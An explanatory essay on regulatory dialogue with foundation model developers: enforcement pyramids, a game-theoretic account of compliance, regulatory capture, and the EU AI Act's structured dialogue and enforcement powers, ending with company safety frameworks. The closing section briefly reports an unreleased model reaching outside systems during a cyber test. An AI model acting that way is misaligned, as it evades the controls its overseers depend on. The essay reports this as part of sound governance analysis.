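# Regular dialogue between regulators and foundation model developers on compliance and self-governance

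## What regulatory dialogue is and when it can work

A foundation model is an AI model trained on very broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. Training a leading model takes so much computing power and money that only a handful of companies do it. These developers supply the many businesses that build products on their models.

Regulatory dialogue consists of ongoing, scheduled exchanges between foundation model developers and the public authority that oversees them. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed that an EU AI Office hold such exchanges about developers' compliance and "industry best practices for self-governance". The regulator does not have to suspect a breach to ask questions. It can ask in March, for example, how a company is testing a model it plans to release in June, when there is nothing yet to investigate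 and perhaps no rule that covers the testing.

Dialogue appeals to regulators because developers have information that regulators lack. A developer knows what data went into its model, which tests its staff ran, which of them went badly, and how the model behaved inside the company in the months before release. Outsiders can probe a released model, but they see little of the rest. Dialogue can also move faster than legislation, which takes years, and a safety test that is useful today may not be useful for next year's model. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) argued that regulators must rely heavily on persuasion in industries where technology changes too fast for detailed regulations to keep up.

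John Scholz's *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (1984) gives an example from air pollution control of what dialogue can achieve. A Californian manufacturer wanted to switch to a thicker oil in its metal rolling instead of installing the scrubber that the law required. It convinced the local agency that the oil would cut hydrocarbon emissions by more than the scrubber, and it saved millions of dollars. An inspector who only applied the rules would have insisted on the scrubber. But a company with a worse idea would have made much the same pitch, so a regulator that listens to such pitches needs a way to tell good ones from bad.

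### What a dialogue consists of

Dialogue is one tool of supervision, which is a regulator's continuing oversight of a firm through meetings, reports and reviews, whether or not anyone suspects a breach. Formal enforcement is the use of legal powers to demand documents from the firm, investigate it, issue orders, impose fines or, as a last resort, have a product withdrawn. Self-governance covers the rules and controls that a company or an industry sets for itself, such as a developer's policy on which dangerous capabilities to test for before a release.

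Suppose a developer tells the regulator at a meeting that it will run one more test of whether its new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The consequences of skipping the test depend on whether the promise falls under self-governance, supervision or formal enforcement, even if the developer's words are the same. Under self-governance alone, the company can drop the test without anyone outside finding out. Under supervision, the regulator asks for the results at the next meeting. Under formal enforcement, the missing test can lead to an order or a fine.

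In practice, each of these depends on the others. *Reframing Compliance* (Baer, 2025) summarizes the usual view of corporate compliance, which is that a firm's internal monitoring helps the government detect and punish wrongdoing. A developer's internal test results are more useful to a regulator that can compel the company to hand them over. But even a regulator with full power to compel disclosure will not know what to request if it does not know which results exist.

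Dialogue is useful for supervision only if it follows some routine procedures. Someone has to set the agenda, and a developer that sets it alone will tend to present problems it has already solved. The participants should include people who ran the tests as well as people who can commit the company, because staff may disclose problems that head office would not. Ayres and Braithwaite report from fieldwork in coal mines and nursing homes that safety managers would often take an inspector aside, explain that head office had refused to pay for a repair, and point out the files that proved it.

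The developer also needs to know what information it must bring, by when, and what happens if an answer is false. Records matter for similar reasons. In one Californian pollution case Scholz investigated, the company sent the agency formal letters about its progress on a substitute for the required equipment, but the agency would discuss them only unofficially, by phone. This let the agency avoid committing itself, but the company had no assurance that the next official would honour the understanding, and an outsider would have had difficulty finding out what the agency had accepted.

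Dialogue can most easily go wrong at the follow-up stage. The Australian nursing-home inspectors whom Braithwaite observed negotiated a draft report with each home, wrote down "Agreed Action Plans", and returned over the next month or two to check whether the home had carried them out. Bank supervisors have sometimes agreed on actions with a bank but failed to follow up, as the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 showed. A regulator that hears "we are working on it" at four meetings in a row needs a settled point at which it stops talking and escalates, meaning that it moves to a stronger measure.

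### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite wrote their book in response to a long debate over whether companies obey the law only under threat of punishment or respond better to persuasion. They argue that a regulator should use both, in an order that depends on how the firm behaves, and call this approach responsive regulation. The regulator starts with persuasion. If the firm does not comply, the regulator sends a warning letter, then seeks civil penalties, then prosecutes, then suspends the firm's licence to operate, and finally revokes it. If the firm begins to comply, the regulator moves back down to milder measures. Ayres and Braithwaite draw these steps as a pyramid because most regulatory activity should take place at the bottom and very little at the top. The steps differ by industry. For a foundation model, the top one might be an order to take the model off the market.

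One reason to start at the bottom is that punishment is expensive. They point out that a mining inspectorate that prosecutes first will spend more time in court than in mines. Managers who see themselves as responsible also resent being treated as criminals, and some start looking for loopholes. Inspectors also learn far more when they come to persuade in a friendly way than when they act like police.

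Friendly dialogue works only because the regulator can credibly threaten punishment. Chester Bowles, who worked at the American price-control agency during the Second World War, estimated from that experience that 20 per cent of firms would obey any rule unconditionally and 5 per cent would try to evade it. The other 75 per cent would probably comply too, provided that the threat to punish the 5 per cent was credible. The percentages are one official's impression and may not be accurate, but the mechanism is plausible because a firm that spends money on compliance does not want to lose ground to a rival that spends nothing. Fear of punishment also helps explain why insiders talk to inspectors. Someone who cooperates expects to be the last person punished, and this motive disappears if the agency never punishes anyone.

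A regulator needs several sanctions of increasing severity, close enough together that it always has a next step it could actually take. A broadcasting regulator whose only real power is to take a television station off the air cannot credibly threaten to do so over a minor breach, because neither politicians nor viewers would accept it, and the station's owners know this. An AI regulator would have the same problem if it could respond to a late safety report only by banning a model that hundreds of millions of people use.

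Some evidence suggests that regulators with large powers tend to treat industry gently. In an earlier study of ninety-six Australian regulators, Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky found a group of agencies, which they called "benign big guns", with immense powers that they never or hardly ever used. Australia's central bank, for example, could take over other banks. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that the study could not measure whether these agencies achieved more than the rest. Its findings fit the theory, but they could also mean that the agencies were too close to their industries to use their powers.

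The book has a second pyramid, which applies to a whole industry instead of one firm. Self-regulation is at the base, and detailed state rules with automatic punishment are at the top. Between these is "enforced self-regulation," in which firms write their own rules and the state ratifies them, then enforces them if the firms do not. This layer is the most relevant to foundation models, because developers were writing their own safety policies before any law required them to.

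### Enforcement as a repeated game

How large does the threat have to be? Scholz gave the argument a mathematical form that allows an answer. One firm and one regulator meet again and again. In each round the firm either complies or evades, and the regulator is either lenient or strict, and neither knows in advance what the other will do. The firm's payoff is one of four values:

| | Lenient regulator | Strict regulator |
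|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | R | S |
| Firm evades | T | P |

The firm's payoffs are ordered T > R > P > S. It does best by evading a lenient regulator (T), because it saves most of the cost of compliance and the regulator leaves it alone. It does worst by complying with a strict one (S), because it bears the cost of a good-faith effort and must also satisfy the letter of every rule. If the two meet only once, the firm does better by evading, whatever the regulator does. A regulator whose payoffs follow the same order does better by being strict. They are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, and end up with evasion and strict enforcement (bottom right) although both would prefer compliance and leniency (top left).

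Repetition can rescue them if the firm cares enough about the next round. Let w be the weight, between 0 and 1, that the firm puts on the next round's payoff compared with this one's. It combines the ordinary discounting of future money with the firm's estimate of the chance that there will be a next round. Suppose the regulator plays tit-for-tat, starting out lenient and then being strict after each round in which the firm evaded and lenient after each round in which it complied.

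A firm that always complies then earns R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − w) in total. A firm that always evades earns T once and P ever after, worth T + wP/(1 − w). Setting the two against each other, steady compliance is at least as good when

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

A craftier firm alternates. It evades, complies for a round to win back the regulator's leniency, and evades again, so that it collects T, S, T, S and so on, worth (T + wS)/(1 − w²). Steady compliance is at least as good as this when

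w ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

Scholz uses the political scientist Robert Axelrod's result that if neither of these two plans beats steady compliance, no other plan does. So tit-for-tat sustains compliance as long as w is at least the larger of the two fractions.

If T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the fractions are 2/4 and 2/3, so the threshold is 2/3. For a firm with w = 0.8, steady compliance is worth 15, permanent evasion 9 and alternation about 13.9, so the firm complies. At w = 0.6, steady compliance is worth 7.5 and alternation about 7.8, so the firm cheats every other round.

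Raising P from 1 to 3 represents a regulator that is stern but has no sanctions. A firm then does as well by evading a strict regulator as by complying with a lenient one. The first fraction becomes 2/2, and the threshold rises to 1. No real firm reaches it, since it would have to value next year's money exactly as much as this year's and be certain that the game will never end. For the firm with w = 0.8, permanent evasion is now worth 17 against 15 for compliance, so cooperation will fail however many meetings the regulator holds.

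Between these two cases, the threshold stays at 2/3 until P reaches 2, because alternation is the stronger temptation up to that point. It then rises, reaching 0.8 when P is 2.5. A regulator could therefore lose some of its powers and notice no change in how firms behave, then lose a little more and see compliance collapse.

Scholz thought most firms would exceed the threshold. In his pollution example the threshold was 0.5, and the cost of capital for an average industrial corporation implied a w of about 0.8. AI developers may not resemble average industrial corporations in this respect. A company that believes the next two years will decide who leads the industry may put very little weight on what a regulator does after that.

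### Detection

The model leaves out rival firms, disagreement inside the firm, and politicians who might change the law halfway through. Baldwin and Black (2007), in *Really responsive regulation*, object that a regulator has to respond to more than a firm's attitude, such as how the firm operates and thinks, and the institutions around the regulator. They also treat detecting wrongdoing as a separate task, which the model omits. This omission is the most serious one for foundation models, because tit-for-tat assumes that the regulator knows after each round what the firm did.

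Scholz accounts for imperfect detection by treating uncertainty as a longer round. If the regulator needs two years instead of one to find out whether the firm complied, then the punishment for evasion is two years away, and a firm with a w of 0.8 per year has an effective w of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. This is below the threshold of about 0.67 in the worked example, so slower detection alone moves the firm from compliance to evasion, even with the same fines. If the regulator never finds out, the firm has every incentive to cheat.

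Dialogue can be useful even without goodwill. If regular meetings, documents and contact with technical staff cut the time it takes to discover evasion from two years to one, they can make compliance the better choice for a firm that would otherwise have evaded. But this holds only if the regulator can check what it hears. If the regulator has no other source of information, a developer that uses the meetings to reassure it delays discovery.

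Regulators who learn a lot from dialogue can also undermine cooperation. Scholz shows that cooperation becomes less attractive if an agency gets better at monitoring cooperative firms but not evasive ones. In one of his numerical examples, the threshold rises from 0.67 to 0.92. With AI, a developer that volunteers a worrying test result could face twenty follow-up questions and a delayed launch, while a competitor that volunteers nothing launches on time. By the following year, neither would volunteer anything. A dialogue that relies on candour therefore needs information duties that bind every developer, and some independent means of finding out what the less forthcoming ones are doing.

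### Capture and the third seat at the table

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the firms it oversees in ways that harm the public. Dialogue makes it more likely because, as Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge, the conditions that let cooperation grow also let capture and corruption grow. Among the ninety-six Australian agencies, the cooperative ones tended to oversee few companies in a single industry, to send the same inspectors to the same companies, and to recruit inspectors from the industry. An AI regulator will find it hard to avoid any of these conditions because there are few developers, and many of the people who understand the technology have worked for one of them.

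They analyse capture with the same game. In their model, lobbying leads the regulator to give the firm's payoff a weight a and its own payoff the remaining weight 1 − a. Suppose the regulator's payoffs mirror the firm's, with the same numbers as before. Against a firm that evades, strictness gives both sides 1, while leniency gives the regulator 0 and the firm 5. A partly captured regulator therefore values strictness at 1 and leniency at 5a, so it prefers leniency once a exceeds 1/5.

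Capture can also be beneficial on this account. An uncaptured regulator is tempted to be strict even with a firm that complies, but it loses this temptation once it cares enough about the harm it does to the firm. With the same numbers, that happens when a exceeds 2/5. Ayres and Braithwaite call the result efficient capture, because it can move both sides from mutual hostility to mutual cooperation. However, as a rises in this example, the regulator becomes lenient with firms that cheat well before it stops being strict with firms that comply. Other payoffs produce the opposite, favourable order, but nothing guarantees it.

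The traditional defences are to rotate staff and limit officials' discretion, but both also make cooperation harder. Ayres and Braithwaite instead propose tripartism, which brings in a public-interest group as a third party. The group receives all the information the regulator has, takes part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and gains the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute. Their simplest example is workplace safety. An elected union representative walks round the factory with the inspector, asks questions at the closing meeting, receives the report and later correspondence, and can take the company to court if the inspector should have done so but did not. When they wrote, most Australian states had recently moved in this direction.

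Firms can capture a public-interest group too. Competition protects against this, because rival groups can seek the seat and each group's members can vote out a representative who gets too close to the firms.

It is harder to see who would fill the third seat in talks about foundation models, because few public-interest groups employ people who could interpret test results. It is harder still to see developers handing over their documents, since test results may contain trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that tripartism fails where the weaker party has no base of power or information, and they suggest that the state pay for technical advisers. Parker (2021), in *From Responsive Regulation to Ecological Compliance*, reports a broader criticism from Steve Tombs and David Whyte, who argue that negotiated enforcement tends to depoliticize a real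 conflict between business and the public interest. A third seat partly answers this criticism, provided that the person in it can refuse to agree and go to court. A group that the regulator only consults is in a much weaker position.

### Tests of the theory

Ayres and Braithwaite drew on extensive fieldwork, but researchers have seldom tested the theory as a whole. Nielsen and Parker (2009) tried to do so in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, using a survey of large Australian businesses about the ACCC, the country's competition and consumer regulator. In 2004 and 2005 they sent questionnaires to 2,321 firms and received 999 usable replies. They asked how the regulator and the firm had reacted to each other during an investigation, and looked for two versions of responsiveness: tit-for-tat, and a style taken from restorative justice, which aims to repair harm and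 rebuild trust.

They found little evidence that the regulator used tit-for-tat. Where it did, they found slight evidence that this affected firms' behaviour and none that it changed their attitudes. The restorative style was associated with better attitudes but no difference in behaviour. These results give the pyramid little support, but a survey cannot fairly test a strategy that the regulator seldom uses.

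A later analysis of the same survey gives the theory more support. Parker and Nielsen (2011), in *The Fels Effect*, sorted 898 of the firms by their opinion of the ACCC. The largest group, 415 firms, saw it as threatening, and 312 saw it as unthreatening. The remaining 171 thought it both strong and fair, and these firms tended to have better attitudes to compliance and better internal compliance management. Even so, a firm's resources and management style probably mattered more than its view of the regulator. The firms also reported on themselves, at a single point in time, so those that already took compliance seriously may have thought better of the regulator for that reason.

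Tit-for-tat also requires the firm to read the regulator's signals correctly, and Dutch research gives some reason to doubt that it will. In *Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority*, Mascini and Van Wijk (2009) combined observation, interviews and a survey, and found that inspectors used different styles in comparable cases and that firms tended to experience inspectors as more coercive than the inspectors intended. A company may therefore start preparing for severe penalties while the official believes she is still relying on persuasion.

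Christine Parker raises a deeper objection in *The “Compliance” Trap* (2006). She studied four Australian cartel cases that the people involved counted among the ACCC's greatest successes. The fines were low. The cartel's estimated profits were more than twice the penalties in a case over electrical transformers, and more than fifty times the penalties in one over fire protection. The ACCC compensated with publicity, long investigations and open moral condemnation, and firms settled. The transport company TNT agreed in a single afternoon to pay 6 million Australian dollars, after an opening demand of 23 million. It then announced that it had dropped its defence for purely commercial reasons and accepted no guilt.

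Parker worries that firms will see this sort of pressure as unfair where a law lacks solid political support. Their commitment to the law then weakens, and the big ones lobby the government to rein the regulator in. She expects most regulators to avoid the fight by enforcing the law softly, and therefore ineffectively. However skilled a regulator is at handling firms, it can escape this trap only with political support from outside. Laws on foundation models are new, and governments and developers still disagree about how much of them is justified, so an AI regulator could fall into the trap with its first large fine. P is fixed in the repeated game, but in Parker's cases a large enough firm can try to change it.

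## The European Parliament's 2023 proposal and what became law

The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, published in April 2021, had no rules for foundation models. The Commission drafts EU laws, the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each amend them, and the three then negotiate the final text in trilogues. Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT. The vote was 499 to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to the law firm K&L Gates in *European Parliament Adopts Negotiating Mandate on European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023).

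### The dialogue clause

The amendments, which the European Parliament (2024) later published in the EU's Official Journal, created a European AI Office. Article 56b listed its nineteen tasks, two of which involved talking to developers. Under point (o), the Office would monitor foundation models and organise a regular dialogue with their developers about compliance. Point (q) described the dialogue in more detail. Under it, the Office would "institutionalize regular dialogue" about whether the models, and the AI systems built on them, complied with Article 28b, which set out developers' duties, and about "industry best practices for self-governance". The overlap between the two points looks like hurried drafting.

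Because the list opened with the word "shall", the Office would have had to hold these talks whether or not anything had gone wrong, and a later director could not have dropped them. But the clause set no interval between meetings and required no minutes, whereas point (l) required the Office to consult its advisory forum every quarter and publish the results on its website. Developers had no duty to attend, although a company that had to satisfy Article 28b would have been unwise to stay away.

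The end of point (q) opened the meetings to national supervisory authorities, market surveillance authorities (which police products already on sale) and notified bodies (organisations that governments approve to certify products), all of which could "attend and contribute". Their attendance mattered because Parliament's AI Office had few powers of its own. National authorities would have held the market surveillance powers over foundation models, while the Office coordinated their joint investigations. If the national authorities had not attended, developers would have been talking to an agency that could do little more than alert others.

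Parliament's proposal gave public-interest groups no seat in the dialogue. Civil society and academics would have sat on the advisory forum with industry, start-ups and trade unions. The forum would have met at least four times a year and could have written opinions, but it could not have questioned a developer or seen its documents. This falls well short of the tripartism that Ayres and Braithwaite recommended. Parliament also applied the EU's access-to-documents regulation to the Office, so a journalist could have asked for its notes of a meeting. But that regulation lets an institution withhold documents whose release would harm a company's commercial interests, and the Office could often have withheld notes about unreleased models on that ground.

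The Office was to be an independent EU body with legal personality, so it could sign contracts and go to court in its own name. Each national supervisory authority would have one vote on its management board, and the Commission's representative would have none. The executive director could not take instructions from any government, which would have been valuable protection if the Office ever had to confront a national champion. Its research duties would also have helped it prepare for meetings. Under point (r), it was to define what counts as a large training run, keep a record of known ones and report each year on how foundation models were developing.

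### What developers would have had to comply with

Article 28b set requirements that developers had to meet before putting any foundation model, including an open-source one, on the market. They had to identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks they could not remove. They had to check their training data for bias and unsuitable sources. Throughout development, they had to test the model for performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity, among other qualities, and they had to involve independent experts in the evaluation. Other requirements covered energy use, instructions for companies building on the model, a quality management system and registration in an EU database. Developers of generative AI also had to guard against illegal output and publish a summary of the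 copyrighted material in their training data.

The word "appropriate" appears six times in the first three of these duties. A developer had to achieve "appropriate levels" of safety by "appropriate methods", and somebody would have had to decide what those terms meant for a particular model. Article 28b referred to the "generally acknowledged state of the art", and in 2023 the people who knew most about it worked for the developers.

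This makes the phrase about self-governance more important than it seems. Suppose that four of six developers told the AI Office that they paid outside specialists to attack their models before each release. The Office could have treated this as the state of the art and asked the other two why they did not do it. Talks about voluntary practice would then have raised the legal minimum. The talks could also have kept that minimum low, because if all six developers declined to let outsiders test a model before release, the Office would have had trouble arguing that the state of the art required it.

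### What industry and civil society wanted

Few of the participants in the debate objected to dialogue. They disagreed about the duties and powers behind it.

Two weeks after the vote, more than 150 executives signed an open letter against Parliament's text, as Fortune (2023) reported. They included the heads of Siemens and Renault, Meta's chief AI scientist and the three founders of Mistral, a French developer. The letter, *Artificial Intelligence*, warned that heavy compliance costs and liability would drive companies and investors out of Europe. The signatories accepted compulsory safety tests before release. But they argued that nobody yet knew much about the real risks or uses of generative AI, so the law should state broad principles and leave the rest to an expert EU body, under a procedure developed "in dialogue with the economy". They wanted a larger role for dialogue and fewer fixed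 duties than Parliament did.

Microsoft's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), a paper sent to the negotiators that September, went through Article 28b line by line. It welcomed separate rules for foundation models and asked for no change to the dialogue clause. It proposed deleting the references to independent experts, because too few qualified auditors existed, and limiting the duty on "reasonably foreseeable" risks to "identified" ones. It argued for the second change on the grounds that a developer cannot predict every use that customers will make of a model. This is a fair point about a model with thousands of uses, but the new wording would have rewarded developers for looking less hard for risks, since a risk they never identified would create no duty. The paper also wrongly described Parliament's amendments as placing the AI Office "within the Commission", although the final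 law did place it there.

Trade associations took similar positions. DIGITALEUROPE (2023), which represents technology companies, asked for central governance that would continuously engage industry and civil society. A joint letter published by DIGITALEUROPE (2023) in November called for information sharing and help with compliance. It rejected special rules for "high-impact" models on the ground that nobody could measure the concept. Fifteen associations led by CCIA Europe wanted rules only for high-risk applications of the models.

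The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, wanted both more dialogue and more binding requirements. In *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023), it backed permanent groups of developers and other interested parties within the advisory forum, so that policymakers would hear quickly about new developments. It also wanted developers to notify regulators when they began a large training run and to pass an assessment by an outside body before release, because research on auditing had found that self-assessments and audits by paid contractors were of lower quality. Britain's civil aviation regulator had more than 1,000 staff and its nuclear regulator about 700, and the institute thought an EU-wide AI regulator should have more funding than either, partly from a compulsory fee on large developers. This may have been its most practical suggestion, because a regulator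 gains little from hearing about test results if it cannot afford staff who understand them.

### The three-country paper

By late October 2023 the negotiators were close to a compromise under which all foundation models would face some transparency duties and the most powerful would face more. In *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, Kohn and van Neerven (2023) describe how the compromise failed. At a Council working group in the second week of November, France and Germany, with Italy's support, turned against binding rules for foundation models, and Parliament's representatives ended a meeting two hours early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of Parliament, told the IAPP that as they left the room he would have put the chance of success at 10 per cent at most (*After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*).

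On 18 November 2023, the three governments circulated their alternative, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Each developer would have to publish a model card, a document describing what a model can do, where it fails and how the company tested it. Its contents would follow "best practices within the developers community". A governance body could help write guidelines and check the cards. Companies could report a developer that broke the code, and the authority would make suspected violations public. There would be no sanctions at first. If developers repeatedly failed to correct breaches of the transparency requirements during an observation period, the EU could analyse the failures and set up a system of sanctions.

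The paper's main argument was that the risks of AI lie in its applications. The same model may draft emails and rank job applicants, and on this view only ranking applicants calls for regulation. The governments also objected to putting "un-tested norms" into law and wanted European companies to be able to compete. Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, told Reuters that regulating applications instead of the technology was necessary "to play in the top AI league worldwide" (*Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation*, Inquirer Technology, 2023). Kohn and van Neerven note that Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha feared regulation would put them at a disadvantage against much larger American and Chinese rivals.

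The point about applications is sound for many everyday harms, but much weaker for dangers that come from what a model can do for anyone with access to it, such as helping to write malicious software. Businesses that build on a model cannot remove such an ability and often cannot test for it properly.

Agnès Callamard, the head of Amnesty International, criticized the proposal, calling the choice between innovation and regulation a "false dichotomy" that technology companies had used for years to escape accountability, the Italian news agency ANSA (2023) reported. Open Future, in *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate*, called "mandatory self-regulation" an oxymoron, because a rule must be one or the other. This goes too far, because under Ayres and Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, firms write the rules and the state enforces them.

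The three-country plan's only immediate penalty was bad publicity, and the EU would have had to create a sanction system after breaches had occurred. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. If sanctions also took three years, a firm using Scholz's weight of 0.8 per year would weight them at about 0.51 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), below the 0.67 threshold in his game, and would have had reason to publish a model card with little detail and wait.

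The Commission offered a compromise text on 19 November. It replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and kept heavier duties for models that posed a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. It also took model cards and voluntary codes from the three governments. Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal on 9 December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted LIBRE and IMCO's position on AI Act*.

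### The AI Office and the duties in the final Act

The final Act omits Article 56b. It includes an AI Office, but one without legal personality, a management board or an independent director. The definition, which Springlex reproduces in *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*, makes the Office a function of the Commission, and any mention of the Office in the Act means the Commission.

This improved on Parliament's design in one respect, because the institution that talks to developers can also fine them and does not depend on a national authority to back up its questions. But the Commission also promotes Europe's AI industry and negotiates trade with the countries where the largest developers are based. The director in Parliament's design, who could have refused instructions, would have been better placed to ignore those interests.

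Developers' duties changed as well. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and Article 55 adds duties for the developers of these models. According to the European Commission's summary, they must assess and reduce systemic risks, evaluate their models, report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity. Article 56 provides for codes of practice, which developers can use to show that they meet both sets of duties. Microsoft had asked for the removal of Parliament's general requirement to bring in independent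 experts, and the Act does not include it.

The duties applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them for these models started only on 2 August 2026. This gave the three governments something like their observation period, but with a fixed end and with sanctions already in the law.

### Structured dialogue

The final Act mentions "structured dialogue" with developers in three places, each time just before the Commission uses a power. For example, a developer's documents might describe tests of whether a new model can carry out cyberattacks but leave out the results of the hardest tests.

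The AI Office could first invite the developer to a structured dialogue and ask why. If the answer does not satisfy it, the Commission can send a request for information under *Article 91*. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Article 91 does not require a warning about fines in the earlier dialogue. A developer therefore risks less by giving misleading answers in the dialogue than in reply to a formal request, so the Office has a reason to put its important questions in writing.

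If the documents are still not enough, the Office can evaluate the model itself, after consulting the board of member state representatives. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, for example when the Act's panel of independent scientists raises an alert. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission may demand access to the model and its source code and appoint outside experts to test it. Before demanding access, the Office may hold another structured dialogue, this time about the developer's internal testing, safeguards and procedures. Of the three, this is closest to what Parliament had in mind, because it covers how the company governs itself.

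If the evaluation shows that the model can break into well-defended networks and that its safeguards are easy to get around, *Article 93* lets the European Commission request that the developer reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. To request measures against a systemic risk, the Commission must have a "serious and substantiated concern" from an evaluation. Here too the Office may hold a structured dialogue first, in which the developer can offer commitments to reduce the risk, such as stronger safeguards by a certain date. The Commission can then make those commitments binding by a formal decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

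Both sides can gain from this. The developer avoids an order and perhaps a fine, and it can fit the remedy to its own technology, much as Scholz's manufacturer did with its thicker oil. The Commission gets an enforceable promise without having to prove that the developer broke the law. EU competition law has used a similar procedure for years. But a settled case leaves the law unclear, because nobody decides what Article 55 required, and the next developer learns only what the Commission was willing to accept. The procedure also covers only models with systemic risk, and only commitments to reduce that risk, so a developer cannot use it to settle a case about its copyright policy.

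Fines under Article 101 can reach 3 per cent of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The percentage sets the limit for any company with turnover above €500 million. The Commission can fine a developer for breaching its duties, giving false information in reply to a request, refusing access to a model or ignoring a measure the Commission has requested. When setting the fine, it must take into account any commitments the developer made under Article 93(3) or a code of practice.

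These powers form a reasonably complete enforcement pyramid, with several steps between a structured dialogue and a ban. However, under all three provisions the Office "may" initiate a dialogue, so it can skip that step, and a developer has no right to one.

### The procedural rules of July 2026

The Commission set out the detailed procedure in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), shortly before its powers began. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*). Some of its provisions change what a structured dialogue means for a developer.

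The Commission has five years to fine a developer for a breach, but an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts that period, so a developer cannot simply prolong the talks until it expires. The overall limit is normally ten years. The same provision lists the invitation among the steps the Commission takes "for the purpose of its investigation or proceedings", alongside requests for information and the opening of a case. A company that is invited will probably send its lawyers, which may make its answers more careful. But Ayres and Braithwaite found that inspectors learn most when firms do not see them as police, and an engineer with doubts about a test is less likely to mention them in a meeting that counts as part of an investigation.

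The regulation also gives the Commission stronger powers to back up the talks. The Commission can demand as much access to a model as the developer's own employees have, including access to its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. It can make the developer switch off logging so that the company cannot see which tests the evaluators run. In an emergency, it can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if it sees a likely breach and a risk of serious damage. It can also reopen a closed case if the developer breaks a binding commitment or if the decision to close the case rested on misleading information. This last provision partly makes up for the lack of a specific penalty for false statements in a dialogue.

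The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the AI Act, left the three articles on structured dialogue unchanged, according to the European Commission's published text, consolidated on 27 July 2026.

The proposal and the law compare as follows:

| | Parliament's proposal, June 2023 | Law in force, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Standing dialogue, at no set interval | Before the Commission requests information, access to a model or corrective measures |
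| Duty or option | The AI Office had to hold it | The AI Office may hold it |
| Who attends | Developers and the AI Office; national authorities and notified bodies could join | The AI Office and one developer |
| Subject | Compliance with Article 28b and best practices for self-governance | The issue behind the planned request, such as internal tests and safeguards |
| Records | No duty to keep or publish minutes; access-to-documents rules apply | The same |
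| Legal effect | None | Restarts the period for imposing fines; the Commission can make some commitments binding |

The final law dropped the open invitation to national authorities and does not require anyone to discuss self-governance regularly. The AI Office can still do so voluntarily, and Article 56 gives it a reason to. Under that article, the Office must aim to ensure that participants in a code of practice report to it regularly on how they are carrying out their commitments. It has since set up a Signatory Taskforce for companies that signed the July 2025 Code of Practice. A developer that has not signed has no such reporting commitment and may not hear from the Office until the Commission is considering a formal request.

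## How company safety frameworks became regulatory standards

Parliament's 2023 proposal referred to "industry best practices for self-governance" without naming any. Safety frameworks have since moved further into law than any other such practice. A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which risks it tests for, which results trigger safeguards and who decides. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published the first one in September 2023, three months after Parliament's vote. Two years later, California passed a law requiring large developers to publish a framework. By then, most leading Western developers had signed the EU's Code of Practice, under which they send their frameworks to the AI Office.

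### How a framework works

A framework consists mostly of if-then rules. The developer chooses which harms are severe enough to plan for, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. For each harm, it describes one or more levels of capability and decides in advance which safeguards a model at each level needs. Staff then test models during training and before release to judge which level each model has reached. If the safeguards for that level are not ready, the developer should hold the model back until they are.

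OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of model capability, High and Critical. For cyberattacks, *Strengthening cyber resilience* defines a High model as one that can break into well-defended systems through previously unknown flaws, or give real help with a stealthy intrusion into a company or industrial site. OpenAI may not release such a model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it, because someone could steal it or it could do damage from inside the company. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision.

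In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an upcoming model. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). An unreleased model had reached outside systems during a cyber test. The company used the pause to strengthen safeguards and prepare a new version of the framework.

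Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophe. It crosses the higher one if it could replace the scarce experts whom a team now needs to develop a new weapon. In the policy's example, a model crosses this higher threshold if it lets a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs finish a job for which the team would otherwise have had to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists.

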